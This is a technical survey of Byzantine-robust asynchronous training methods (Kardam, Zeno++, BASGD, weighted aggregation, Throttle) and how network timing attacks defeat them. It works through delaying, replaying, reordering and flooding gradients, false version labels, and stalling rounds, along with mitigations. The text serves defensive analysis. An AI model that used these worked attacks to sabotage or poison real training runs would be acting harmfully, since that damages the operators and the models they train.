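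Congestion usually affects everything on a link. It is a less likely explanation if updates between two sites are late but small test messages arrive on time, or if one site's updates are late but those of another site on the same link are not. A busy link slows large transfers more than small ones, so the test messages should sometimes be as large as an update.

The strongest sign of an attack is a link between delay and content. Suppose a site sends 100 updates, of which 20 contain mostly Finnish text, and 10 of the 100 arrive late. If delay were unrelated to content, the chance that all 10 late updates would be among the 20 Finnish ones is about one in 94 million. The comparison must count only travel time, because Finnish texts might take longer to process. Delays that begin shortly before the end of training, or just before a reduction in step size, would also be suspicious, because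 unrelated delays would be unlikely to begin at those times.

If a worker sends its update over the main link and the short signed record over another network, the server can detect an update that an attacker is holding back. When the record arrives without the update, the worker has finished and the fault lies on the main link. The record uses almost no bandwidth, and the attacker would have to control both routes to hide the delay.

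An operator can also make it harder for an attacker to choose which messages to delay. TLS lets the sender pad its records and send empty ones, so that updates, test messages and idle periods look more alike from outside. Rescorla warns that strong protection of this kind reduces speed and uses more bandwidth. Padding also can't hide which site the traffic comes from, so an attacker can still add the same delay to everything from one site. This leaves no pattern in the content, and in the logs it looks like the delay from a longer cable. To detect it, the operator would have to compare the delay with the known route, or send some traffic another way and see whether the delay disappears.

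## How does Kardam filter and down-weight stale updates, and where does it fail?

The training algorithm Kardam rejects gradients that differ too much from recent ones, limits how often each worker can contribute, and gives late gradients less weight. It should stop most replays of very old gradients. But it can reject honest gradients that are late, and colluding workers can get copies of recent gradients past it. In tests by two other groups, Kardam discarded between half and nearly all of the honest gradients during an attack.

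*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) introduced Kardam as the first asynchronous SGD algorithm to tolerate Byzantine workers. It assumes that up to f of the n workers are Byzantine and that the server knows f but not which workers are Byzantine. The Byzantine workers may see everyone's gradients and work together. Most of the examples below use ten workers and f = 3, as in the paper's main experiments.

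### Comparing each gradient with the last one accepted

When a model moves a short way, its gradient should change only a little. The ratio between the two changes is an estimate of the Lipschitz coefficient, which limits how fast the gradient can change. In Kardam, each worker p calculates this ratio from its own last two gradients:

K(p) = ‖g(p) − g_prev(p)‖ / ‖x(p) − x_prev(p)‖

Here x(p) and x_prev(p) are the two model versions that the worker used, and the double bars stand for length. When a gradient arrives, the server calculates a similar ratio by comparing it with the last gradient it accepted, whoever sent that one:

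K_server = ‖g(p) − g(last)‖ / ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖

The Lipschitz filter accepts the gradient if K_server is no larger than a threshold taken from the workers' ratios. With ten workers and f = 3, the threshold is the seventh smallest of the ten ratios.

Byzantine workers can report false ratios, but they can't push the threshold outside the range of the honest workers' ratios. Suppose three of ten workers are Byzantine and the threshold is the seventh smallest ratio. If all three report zero, the threshold is the fourth smallest honest ratio. If they all report enormous numbers, it is the largest honest ratio. The proof in the supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* relies on this property.

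The one-number example with the loss x²/2 and a step size of 0.1 shows what the filter catches. Every worker's own ratio is 1, because the gradient changes exactly as fast as x does, so the threshold is also 1. Suppose the server has just applied a gradient of 1, which moved the model from 1 to 0.9:

| Next gradient to arrive | Value | K_server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and honest | 0.9 | 1 | Accepted |
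| Hostile, −10 times the honest gradient | −9 | 100 | Rejected |
| Replay of a gradient computed at x = 10 | 10 | 90 | Rejected |
| Honest but 12 versions late | 3.19 | 21.9 | Rejected |
| Copy of the gradient just accepted | 1 | 0 | Accepted |

The filter rejects the replay from x = 10, which did the most damage in the earlier calculations. But it also rejects the honest gradient that is 12 versions late, because the ratio doesn't account for a gradient's age. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will remove gradients from some fast workers that reach a strongly curved region before the others, and from some slow workers that are still in such a region after the others have left. An attacker can therefore get an honest worker's gradients rejected by delaying them until the model has moved on, even if the server has no staleness limit.

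The order of arrival also matters, because the server compares each gradient with the last accepted one. A relay that can read the gradients could make an unwanted gradient more likely to fail the filter by delivering it straight after a very different one. This would not require a long delay. The attack should be easier when sites hold different data, because honest gradients then differ more. Damaskinos and colleagues assume that all workers draw from the same data and did not test such an attack.

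An attacker can also design a message to pass this kind of test. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) adapts the Lipschitz filter so that workers can check the models they receive from servers. According to the paper, a malicious server could craft a model that passes this filter but is arbitrarily far from the correct ones. The paper therefore adds a second filter that limits the distance between successive models.

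Kardam's two ratios are also hard to compare because they divide by different distances. The server divides by the length of one model update, while a worker divides by the distance between two model versions it used, which are about ten updates apart when there are ten workers. That distance is about ten times the length of one update if the updates all point the same way, and about three times if their directions are random. If random error accounts for most of the difference between gradients, an honest gradient's ratio at the server would be roughly 3 to 10 times the ratios that set the threshold, and the filter would reject most honest work. This estimate is based on the printed definitions, and the published program may work differently.

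### Seven gradients from seven workers

A gradient that passes the Lipschitz filter then goes through a frequency filter. The server keeps a list of the workers that supplied the last 2f accepted gradients and adds the new sender to the end. It accepts the gradient only if the f most frequent senders on the list appear no more than f times in total.

With f = 3, the list has seven entries, and the three most frequent senders may fill only three of them. If any worker appeared twice, the top three would fill at least four, so the seven gradients must come from seven different workers. At most three of those workers are Byzantine, so at least four of any seven gradients accepted in a row are honest.

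Damaskinos and colleagues describe the filter's purpose more loosely, as limiting a single worker to f gradients in a row, but their proof needs the stricter rule. Under the looser limit, three Byzantine workers allowed three gradients each could supply all seven. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open to what extent the stricter rule is too harsh for asynchronous training, and note that it can force workers to take turns in a shuffled order. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) calls it too harsh for asynchronous systems.

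A network attacker can exploit this rule to stop the run. If the attacker withholds messages from four of the ten workers, the server must reject every further gradient once the remaining six are all on the list. If the three Byzantine workers also stay silent, the attacker needs to withhold messages from only one honest worker. The supplement argues that training continues when the Byzantine workers stop sending, because at least 2f + 1 honest workers remain. But with ten workers, exactly seven remain, so all seven must take turns and training can go no faster than the slowest of them. The frequency filter then works much like the quorum in Decoupled DiLoCo, set to seven of ten workers.

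### Why the server needs a limit

Theorem 2 in the paper explains why Kardam accepts this cost. It states that an asynchronous algorithm cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker if there is no limit on either of two things:

- how long a worker's messages can be late
- how many gradients the server may accept in a row from one worker

In the proof, every honest gradient is still in transit while one Byzantine worker keeps sending. The server applies only that worker's gradients, so the worker can move the model anywhere. Damaskinos and colleagues also argue from distributed computing theory that an algorithm without either limit could be used to make machines agree on a value despite unlimited delays and Byzantine participants, which was proved impossible in 1985.

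A network attacker and a single dishonest worker could together produce the run in Theorem 2's proof, so the theorem is directly relevant to timing attacks. Similarly, an accomplice could leave a malicious learner alone in every Decoupled DiLoCo merge when the quorum is 1. An operator can't guarantee that messages arrive on time when someone else controls the link, so the practical choice is to limit how much the server accepts from each worker. With that limit, the same delays stop the training but no longer give one worker control of the model.

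The proof also assumes that the server accepts whatever the Byzantine worker sends. A later method, Zeno++, avoids the problem by keeping trusted data on the server and rejecting gradients that raise the loss on that data.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns how much honest work passes the Lipschitz filter. The paper gives these limits:

(n − 2f) / (n − f) ≤ share of honest work that passes ≤ (n − f) / n

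For ten workers and f = 3, the limits are 4/7 (0.57) and 7/10 (0.70). The upper limit applies when every worker is honest, because the filter still removes the three gradients with the highest ratios. In the worst case, the three Byzantine workers send gradients with tiny ratios, so the filter accepts them and removes three honest gradients instead, leaving four of the seven honest ones. The paper defines the share as a fraction of all updates that reach the server, which would make the worst case 4/10, or 0.40. The lower limit of 0.57 therefore only makes sense as a share of the honest workers or of the accepted gradients.

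Theorem 3 contains the main guarantee. After an initial period, the gradients that Kardam accepts point on average within an angle α of the true gradient, where

sin α ≈ (typical random error of an honest gradient) / (length of the true gradient)

If the error is half as long as the true gradient, α is about 30 degrees, so the model still moves downhill on average. If the error is as long as the true gradient, α reaches 90 degrees and the theorem gives no guarantee. True gradients are usually shortest near the end of training, so the guarantee is weakest when many of the timing attacks in earlier sections work best.

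The theorem requires more than 3f + 1 workers, which means at least 11 when f = 3. The main experiments used ten workers with f = 3, so they narrowly miss this condition. With ten workers, the operator could assume at most two Byzantine ones. The abstract nevertheless states that Kardam withstands one third Byzantine workers.

The proof in the supplement also relies on shortening any step whose gradient exceeds a maximum length. The printed algorithm has no such limit, so an operator who wants the guarantee would need to add one. The guarantee also requires the step size to shrink towards zero, but DiLoCo's outer step size is constant.

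A separate theorem bounds the average squared length of the true gradient over the run, which should be small if training succeeds. However, the bound includes the term K²D², which does not shrink with more training. Here K is the largest Lipschitz coefficient and D limits the size of the model's parameters. If the optimum is at zero, no gradient within that limit can be longer than KD anyway, so the bound gives little information about how well the model has trained.

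### How much weight a late gradient gets

Kardam's third part is damping. The server multiplies each accepted gradient by a weight Λ(τ), which is 1 for a fresh gradient and decreases with staleness τ. The operator chooses the formula. Damaskinos and colleagues compare 1/(1+τ), which comes from an earlier method called DynSGD, with two exponential formulas:

| Staleness (τ) | 1/(1+τ) | e^(−0.2τ) | e^(−0.5τ) |
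|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| 12 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.0025 |
| 24 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.000006 |

The formula e^(−0.2τ) gives late gradients more weight than 1/(1+τ) does up to a staleness of 13, and gives very late ones much less. It would reduce the weight of the gradient held for 44 steps in the earlier attack to 0.00015, making that attack harmless.

The damping can disappear completely, however, if the operator uses the learning rate in the paper's Definition 5. The server collects M gradients before each update, and the definition multiplies the ordinary step size γ by

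μ = M / (sum of the M gradients' weights)

In fully asynchronous training M is 1, so a gradient with weight λ has μ = 1/λ. The resulting step is

γ · (1/λ) · λ · g = γ · g

**The two factors cancel, and the server applies the late gradient at full strength.** The supplement confirms this by replacing the product of the adaptive learning rate and the sum of the weights with γM. The same happens for any M if all the gradients in a batch are equally late, just as a uniform delay canceled the weights in gated Adam.

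Damping does make late gradients count less than fresh ones when the delays within a batch differ. Suppose M is 4, the weight is e^(−0.2τ), and the batch has three fresh gradients and one that is 12 versions late. Then μ is 1.29, so each fresh gradient counts 1.29 times and the late one counts 0.12 times.

The adaptive learning rate also makes the theoretical guarantee vulnerable to delay. The main term in the paper's estimate of training time is proportional to the largest μ that occurs during the run. With M = 1, delaying a single accepted gradient by 44 versions raises this maximum to 45 under 1/(1+τ), or to about 6,600 under e^(−0.2τ). The term shrinks only with the square root of the number of updates, so compensating would take about 2,000 times as many updates even under 1/(1+τ). This makes the guarantee useless, but a single late gradient may slow the actual run far less.

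An operator can keep the damping by using an ordinary step size without μ. The choice of damping formula clearly affected the results of the original experiments, so they probably used such a step size or a larger M.

### The original experiments

Damaskinos and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100 with ten workers and batches of 100 images. They drew each gradient's staleness at random from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. In most runs, every worker was honest.

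Asynchronous training diverged without damping, but damping let the model learn, though more slowly than in synchronous training. Progress was faster with e^(−0.2τ) than with 1/(1+τ), while e^(−0.5τ) was slower because it reduced many gradients to almost nothing. When delays were much longer, e^(−0.2τ) had the same problem and 1/(1+τ) did better. Tests on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, gave similar results. An operator who chooses a formula to suit normal delays could therefore lose much of a site's work if an attacker lengthens the delays.

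The filters removed 27.9% of the gradients when the server used 1/(1+τ) and 19.6% when it used e^(−0.2τ). Damaskinos and colleagues repeat these figures on their conference poster and confirm that they used ten workers with f = 3. Both figures are below the 30% that Theorem 1 predicts for the Lipschitz filter alone, even though they should also include rejections by the frequency filter. They also don't fit the calculation above, in which most honest gradients failed. Random error may have mattered less in these runs, or the program may have used a different ratio.

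Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam against only one attack, in which three of the ten workers sent −10 times their honest gradient. They did not test replay, deliberate delay or reordering. Kardam rejected every hostile gradient, but this attack is fairly easy to detect because it changes both the direction and the length of the gradient. The paper doesn't report how many honest gradients Kardam rejected in the same test. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that nobody can test every possible attack, so they rely on proofs for security and use experiments mainly to measure Kardam's overhead.

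### Replaying a recent gradient

Resending the last accepted gradient is the simplest way past the Lipschitz filter. The difference between the two gradients is zero, so K_server is zero and the copy passes at any threshold. According to the proof of Theorem 1, the best attack is to send gradients with tiny ratios that pass the filter while keeping the model from changing. A replayed gradient has the smallest possible ratio but does change the model.

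One copy usually does little harm. In the example above, it moves the model from 0.9 to 0.8, closer to the optimum at 0. But the copy becomes the last accepted gradient, so the next copy also has a ratio of zero. With the Lipschitz filter alone, an attacker could keep sending copies after the model passes the optimum. After 20 copies, the model would be at −1.1 and still moving away.

Accepting a copy can also cause the server to reject honest gradients. After the first copy, a fresh honest gradient is 0.8, while the last accepted one is still 1. The ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, above the threshold of 1, so the server rejects the fresh gradient. This example has no noise, so the threshold is unrealistically exact. With real data, some honest gradients would still pass.

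The frequency filter prevents the long series of copies by rejecting an immediate replay from the same worker, which is already on the list. But three Byzantine workers can still send one copy each. If all ten workers take turns, and the three Byzantine ones always copy the same honest worker straight after its turn, that worker's gradients make up 4 of every 10 accepted updates. The Lipschitz filter can't detect the copies, since each has a ratio of zero. When sites hold different data, the copying favors the copied worker's data, as in the mimic attack.

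An outsider could also replay a slightly older gradient from an honest worker who is no longer on the list. If the copy resembles the last accepted gradient, it may pass both filters, and the server would then reject the worker's genuine new gradient until six other workers had contributed. A one-time issue number for each model would prevent this, because the server would reject the copy before it reached Kardam's filters. These attacks all follow from the published rules, but no one has tested them experimentally.

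### A false version label

Each worker labels its gradient with the model version it used. The server doesn't use this label to calculate K_server, so a false label doesn't help a gradient pass the Lipschitz filter, but it does change the damping. With damping of e^(−0.2τ), a worker that labels a gradient as fresh when it is 12 versions old raises its weight from 0.091 to 1, a factor of 11. For a gradient that is 24 versions old, the factor is about 120.

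With M = 1 and the adaptive learning rate, a false label would change nothing, because the server applies every accepted gradient at full strength. With larger batches, a false label can be effective when combined with a network attack. Suppose M is 4, and an accomplice on the network delays three honest gradients by 12 versions. A Byzantine worker then submits the fourth gradient and labels it fresh. The four weights sum to 1.27, so the Byzantine gradient has 79% of the weight. The adaptive learning rate also multiplies the update by 3.1 to compensate for the low weights, so the Byzantine gradient counts three times as much as it would in an ordinary batch.

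The Byzantine worker doesn't need a false label if its gradient really is fresh, so the server's record of issued versions, described earlier, would not stop this attack. The server could limit the damage by capping μ or any one gradient's share of an update.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Zeno++*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) criticized Kardam for assuming a weak attacker. Kardam must identify the sender of each gradient, because it stores a ratio for every worker and counts how often each contributes. A Byzantine worker that can label its gradients with another worker's number could evade both checks. Xie and colleagues point out that a synchronous server can discard messages with duplicate numbers in a round, but an asynchronous server can't, because it normally receives several messages from each worker.

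They also object that Kardam needs at least q + 1 honest gradients among any 2q + 1 in a row, where q is the number of Byzantine workers. They treat this as an assumption about the messages that arrive, and a fast attacker can easily break it. In the original paper, however, the frequency filter enforces the condition on the gradients the server accepts. The criticism is therefore strongest when attackers can fake identities, since the filter then counts the wrong senders.

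In experiments comparing Kardam with Zeno++, ten workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with random delays, and four or eight of them sent the honest gradient multiplied by −10. Kardam rejected all the hostile gradients but also nearly 99% of the honest ones, and it did worse than a server training alone on 2,500 images. This is weak evidence against Kardam as designed, because it is only claimed to work when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, and here 40% or 80% were. In a fairer test, without any attack, Kardam trained more slowly than Zeno++, especially when delays were longer.

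Yang and Li tested Kardam well within its limits in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), which introduces a competing method, BASGD. Only three of the 30 workers were Byzantine, and those three again sent −10 times the honest gradient. The table shows how many gradients Kardam rejected at three values of f while training a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10.

| f set by the operator | Honest, by frequency filter | Honest, by Lipschitz filter | Honest, total | Hostile, total |
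|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 41% | 51.12% | 51.08% |
| 8 | 28% | 28% | 56.53% | 56.44% |
| 14 | 85% | 4% | 89.07% | 89.08% |

Hostile gradients made up a tenth of all gradients before filtering and a tenth of those accepted, so the filters did no better than chance. The model did not converge. If an honest gradient counts as +1 and a hostile one as −10, the average accepted gradient is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−10) = −0.1, so the average step was slightly uphill.

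The structure of the filters may explain some of these figures. With f = 14, any 29 consecutive accepted gradients must come from 29 different workers, so almost all 30 workers have to take turns. This fits the 85% rejected by the frequency filter. With f = 3, the Lipschitz filter should remove at most 11% of the honest gradients under Theorem 1, but it removed 41%, possibly because the next gradient is compared with the last accepted one. If that one is hostile, an honest gradient looks suspicious and another hostile one looks normal. Yang and Li did not test this explanation.

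Without an attack, Kardam learned about as fast per pass over the data as ordinary asynchronous SGD and lost only a little accuracy. It took about 1,520 seconds, compared with 1,170 for the ordinary method. When Byzantine workers added random noise to their gradients, Kardam still converged but lost significant accuracy.

Experiments give conflicting results for how many hostile gradients Kardam catches. Damaskinos and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both report 100%, while Yang and Li report 51% with the two-part filter at the setting most favorable to honest work. The experiments used different models, delays and numbers of workers, and may have used different programs. Yang and Li's result deserves more weight than the 99% figure from *Zeno++* because their set-up meets Kardam's own conditions for f = 3 and f = 8. But both critical papers promote a rival method, and neither explains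 the contradiction. Running the original program on Yang and Li's set-up could resolve it.

Later papers mostly repeat the criticism. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) says that Kardam may discard correct gradients under attack, and *SecureAFL* (2026) still includes Kardam in its comparison.

### What authenticated identities would fix

If workers sign their updates and the keys remain secret, no worker can use another worker's number, which answers the criticism about faked identities. The frequency filter then counts the right senders, and nobody can overwrite another worker's stored ratio. A company can easily set up signing between its own data centers. In a run that anyone can join, however, one person may be able to register many valid identities, so signatures alone can't keep the number of Byzantine workers below f.

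Signatures would probably not have changed Yang and Li's results, because the attackers altered gradients and did not fake identities. Signatures also don't stop colluding workers from copying a recent gradient under their own names, and the Lipschitz filter can still reject an honest gradient that an attacker has delayed.

None of these experiments used DiLoCo. With eight sites, Theorem 3 would allow f = 2, and the frequency filter would require any five merged updates in a row to come from five different sites. An attacker could stop such a run by holding back updates from four sites, the same number needed to stop a run with a quorum of five. Damping may also help less in DiLoCo than in ordinary training, since Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight of late pseudo-gradients barely helped.

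## Do later robust methods handle hostile timing better?

Later methods limit flooding better than Kardam does, but none of the four described here fully withstands an attacker who holds back honest updates. The attacker can stall a method that waits for missing workers, while going ahead without them gives more influence to the workers whose messages still arrive. Only one of the four papers tested a timing attack, and that attack was flooding.

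### Comparing each gradient with trusted data

Xie and colleagues designed Zeno++ for workers that may be anonymous, very late and mostly hostile. The server keeps a small set of trusted data, separate from the training data, and calculates a gradient v on it, called the validation gradient. When a worker's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v. It accepts the result, g, if

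γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

Here γ is the step size. The first term estimates how much the step would reduce the loss on the trusted data, and is large when g and v point the same way. The second term is a penalty for large steps, and ε sets how far below zero the score may fall. Since g and v have the same length, the test is equivalent to

cosine of the angle between g and v ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

The experiments used γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. If v has length 1, the cosine must be at least −0.08, so the server accepts any gradient within about 95 degrees of v.

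Recalculating v for every arrival would take a lot of computation, so the server does it in the background, when it is idle or after every k updates. With k = 10 and 128 trusted images per calculation, the server processed an average of only 12.8 trusted images per update. The convergence proof requires v to be at most k versions old but sets no limit on how late the workers may be, so an attacker can't break this condition by delaying their messages. Flooding might break it if updates arrive too fast for the server to finish a new v in time. The server could prevent this by pausing updates until the new v is ready.

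Rescaling makes replaying a large early gradient much less harmful. In the earlier one-number example, five copies of the gradient from x = 10 moved the model from 1 to −4. If the server has just calculated v at x = 1, Zeno++ shrinks each copy from 10 to 1, so the five copies move the model only from 1 to 0.5.

The test is weakest near the end of training, when gradients are short. Once v is shorter than about 0.31, the required cosine falls below −1, so every gradient passes, even one that points straight uphill. A hostile worker could then flood the server with uphill gradients and push the model away from the optimum until v grows past that length. The rescaling would keep each push small. Xie and colleagues found that ε generally made little difference, but they did not test flooding.

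Delay can waste a site's work under Zeno++, because an honest gradient may fail the test if the model has changed by the time the gradient arrives. But many late gradients would probably still pass, at full weight, because Zeno, the synchronous method Zeno++ is based on, could barely distinguish old gradients from fresh ones in the experiment described earlier. Zeno++ also can't detect that a site's gradients are missing. If an attacker blocks the only site with Finnish text, the gradients from the other sites can all pass the test while the model learns no Finnish.

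In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, Zeno++ with four hostile workers out of ten trained only slightly more slowly than ordinary asynchronous SGD did without an attack. With eight, it still made reasonable progress. It rejected about half of the honest gradients. Another test used swapped labels instead of reversed gradients, but none of the tests included a timing attack.

The theoretical error bound is too loose to add much to these results. With the experiments' settings, the part of the bound that more training can't reduce is at least 5,000 times the largest squared gradient the theorem allows, ignoring constant factors.

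Trusted data may also be hard to obtain. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* points out that storing data on the server can create privacy or legal risks in federated learning.

AsyncFilter, presented at the Middleware conference in 2024, tries to detect poisoned updates among stale ones. A genuine update that an attacker has delayed isn't poisoned, so even a perfect filter of this kind would let it through.

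### Waiting until every buffer has a gradient

BASGD, the method in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, needs no trusted data. The server divides the workers among B buffers. With 15 workers and five buffers, for example, workers 0, 5 and 10 share buffer 0. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the latest model. The server updates the model only when every buffer contains at least one gradient. To do so, it combines the B averages with a robust rule, such as the median, and then empties the buffers.

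This design limits flooding well. A hostile worker that sends 1,000 gradients can spoil the average in its own buffer but can't affect the other buffers. With five buffers, the median tolerates two spoiled ones, so two hostile workers can't control the result however fast they send. Blocking honest workers also doesn't give hostile ones more buffers.

The attacker can instead hold back every worker assigned to one buffer. If the server hasn't updated the model for Δ seconds, BASGD empties all the buffers and divides the workers that have recently responded equally among them. If workers 0, 5 and 10 are silent, the other 12 then fill all five buffers and training continues. The attack delays training by Δ seconds and makes the server discard all the gradients that were waiting in the buffers.

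An attacker can avoid triggering the rule by releasing a message just before the time limit, Δ, expires. The main image test had 30 workers, ten buffers and a Δ of one second. Delaying messages from the three workers of one buffer by 0.9 seconds before each update would limit the server to about 1,300 updates in the 1,191 seconds that a run took. Without the delay, the run's 320,000 gradients could have supplied up to 32,000 updates. Each delayed update would average more gradients and so be less noisy, which would make up for some of the lost updates.

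An attacker could also wait for the timeout to trigger a new assignment, then hold back a different buffer's workers. Repeating this could stop the run without silencing any site permanently. A secret random assignment would make this harder, because the attacker would have to guess which workers share a buffer. These attacks follow from the published algorithm, but the paper doesn't test them.

Replaying a gradient within the same update does little harm. If a buffer contains only that gradient, a second copy leaves the average unchanged. Replaying old gradients from several workers is more dangerous. If the server accepts repeats, an outsider could put old gradients from three different workers into three of the five buffers as soon as the server empties them. If the other two buffers receive gradients before new ones reach those three, the median comes from the old gradients. One-time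 issue numbers would prevent this.

The convergence proof allows only a few workers to have long delays. It assumes that at most r workers are either hostile or honest but more than τmax versions late. For example, if r is 2 and one worker is hostile, an attacker can break this assumption by making two honest workers more than τmax versions late.

The CIFAR-10 tests of Kardam described earlier also covered BASGD. Three or six of the 30 workers were hostile, and the delays were random. Besides noisy and reversed gradients, the tests included two attacks based on reading the honest gradients:

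- **Fall of Empires** sends −6 times the honest average.
- **A Little Is Enough** shifts each number slightly away from the honest average, so that the fake gradient still looks normal.

BASGDm is a version of BASGD in which workers send a running average of their gradients instead of the latest one. It clearly outperformed Kardam in every case except the A Little Is Enough attack with three hostile workers, where all the methods did about equally well. It took only 2% to 10% longer than ordinary asynchronous SGD. It also beat Kardam in tests with a small language model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. None of these tests included flooding or a deliberate delay. The protection also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, and more buffers lowered it further.

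### Giving more weight to workers that report more often

In *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2024), the server stores the latest result from every worker and counts how many updates each has sent. When a new result arrives, the server replaces that worker's old one and adds one to the worker's count. It then combines all the stored results, without waiting for a buffer to fill, using a robust rule that weights each worker by its count.

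The weights reflect how accurate each result should be. Workers send a corrected form of momentum that uses all their past samples, so an honest worker's squared random error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates it has sent. A worker that has sent 1,000 updates should therefore get more weight than one that has sent ten.

The method requires hostile workers to supply less than half of all updates at every point in the run. Dahan and Levy consider this more natural than limiting the number of hostile workers, because fast workers affect asynchronous training more than slow ones. However, an attacker can raise the hostile share just by slowing honest workers.

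Suppose three hostile and seven honest workers each send one update per second, so 30% of updates are hostile. A network attacker then slows five of the honest workers fivefold. The honest workers now send 2 + 5/5 = 3 updates per second, the same as the hostile workers, so 50% of updates are hostile and the guarantee no longer applies.

If honest workers report +1 and hostile ones report −10, the weighted median behaves as follows:

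| Hostile share of updates | Weighted median |
|---|---|
| 30% | +1 |
| Exactly 50% | −4.5 |
| Above 50% | −10 |

The guarantee weakens well before the share reaches 50%. The error bound for the weighted median includes the factor (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))², where λ is the share. The factor is about 3 when λ is 30%, 30 when it is 45% and 650 when it is 49%.

The server counts updates from the beginning of the run, so an attack that starts late takes time to work. After a clean period, slowing five honest workers fivefold moves the hostile share towards 50%, but the share never reaches it. Withholding all seven honest workers' updates would bring the share to 50% after a further 1.33 times the length of the clean period. Flooding is much faster, reaching 50% after 17% of the length of the clean period if the three hostile workers each send ten updates per second. An operator could cap each worker's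 count to limit this, but would lose some of the benefit of the weights.

A site that withholds results doesn't immediately lose its influence, because the server keeps using the site's last result at full weight, in effect replaying it at every step. The method is designed to tolerate this to some extent. Workers calculate gradients on a weighted average of all past models, which changes more and more slowly, so old results go out of date slowly too.

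An outsider could also replay an honest worker's update to raise that worker's count, if the server accepts repeats. With ten workers that have sent 100 updates each, 801 copies would give one worker more than half the total weight. The weighted median would then return that worker's result.

The guarantee also assumes that delays don't depend on the data and that each worker's longest delay is at most K times its shortest. If a worker's updates are normally ten versions late and an attacker makes a single one 1,000 versions late, K rises to 100. In the worst case, guaranteeing the same accuracy then takes 10,000 times as many updates, though actual training might suffer far less than this bound suggests. The theory covers only convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

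Dahan and Levy tested small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine or 17 workers. Up to eight were hostile and swapped labels, reversed gradients or used attacks based on the honest workers' results. Weighted rules consistently gave higher accuracy than unweighted ones when workers ran at different speeds.

The simulation fixed the hostile share at between 10% and 40%, so it did not test what happens when an attacker pushes the share past half. The highest share may have been 33% rather than 40%. Otsuka and colleagues, who reused the published program, report that a setting of 40% makes every third update hostile.

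### Reducing the weight of repeated updates

Otsuka and colleagues designed Throttle without assuming anything about the hostile share of updates. It divides training into rounds. A client's first update in a round has a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of clients. Its second has a weight of 1/q, its third 1/q², and so on, where q is a number above 1 that the operator chooses. The server applies each update when it arrives, multiplying the step size by the update's weight.

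A round ends when every client has reported at least once. The server then sends all clients the current model, tells them to abandon any unfinished calculation and resets the weights. With a very large q, the method becomes synchronous training, because only each client's first update counts. With q close to 1, it is almost ordinary asynchronous SGD.

However many updates a client sends in a round, their total weight can't exceed

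1/n + 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ + … = 1/n + 1/(q − 1)

The table gives the total weight for one of 20 clients, using the two values of q from the experiments.

| Updates from one client in a round | Ordinary asynchronous SGD | Throttle, q = 1.1 | Throttle, q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.05 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.05 | 2.05 |

The limit prevents endless flooding but can still let one client outweigh all the others. If the other 19 clients each report only once, their combined weight is 0.95, less than half the flooding client's 2.05. An accomplice on the network could arrange this by letting each honest client's first update through, blocking its later ones, and delaying the last client's first update until the flooding client has sent enough.

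A replayed update can get more weight than the original. With 20 clients and q = 1.5, the first copy of an honest client's update has a weight of 0.67, about 13 times the original's 0.05. Further copies get less and less weight, so the total stays below the limit. A server that checks issue numbers would reject the copies.

Throttle also shortens updates that are too long. It limits how far first updates can be from a reference point based on the previous round, and it limits the length of repeated updates directly, so a client can't get around the weights by sending very large gradients.

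The convergence theorem holds for any hostile share of updates, but it allows an error that more training doesn't remove. This error grows with the square of the number of hostile clients and shrinks as q rises. With five hostile clients among 20 and q = 1.5, it is at least 2.4 times the largest possible squared gradient, before constant factors, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that setting.

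### One missing client can stop Throttle

A larger q also makes Throttle more vulnerable to withholding. If one client's first update never arrives, the round stays open. The other clients keep computing and sending updates, but the weights given to those updates shrink towards zero. With q = 1.5, a client's 11th update in the round has a weight of 0.017.

The model can therefore move only a limited distance, however long the clients continue. Suppose eight clients train the one-number model with a step size of 0.1, and an attacker withholds everything from one of them. If the other seven keep sending fresh gradients, the model approaches the following distance from the optimum and then effectively stops:

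| q | Largest total weight of one client | Distance left, as a share of the starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 0.07% |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 45% |

A q of 1.1 barely limits flooding but lets the run make considerable progress without the missing client. A q of 2 limits flooding much better, but one missing client then stops the model only a little more than halfway to the optimum. These figures follow from the published weights, but Otsuka and colleagues did not test this attack.

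A hostile client can cause the same stall by sending nothing, so no network attacker is necessary. The operator might not notice at first, because the honest clients would be busy and updates would keep arriving. The theorem doesn't rule out the stall, because it measures progress by the total weight of the updates rather than by time, and that total has an upper limit in an open round.

The published algorithm has no timeout. Adding one would restart the weights, but it would let an attacker exclude a site by delaying its first update past the deadline. Each restart would also give a flooding client a new allowance, so a short timeout would weaken the protection against flooding.

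An attacker who controls one client's messages can also choose when a round ends. Every restart discards up to n − 1 unfinished gradients from the other clients. This loss is small in ordinary training, but if Throttle were used with DiLoCo, each unfinished update could contain hundreds of local steps.

### What the flooding tests found

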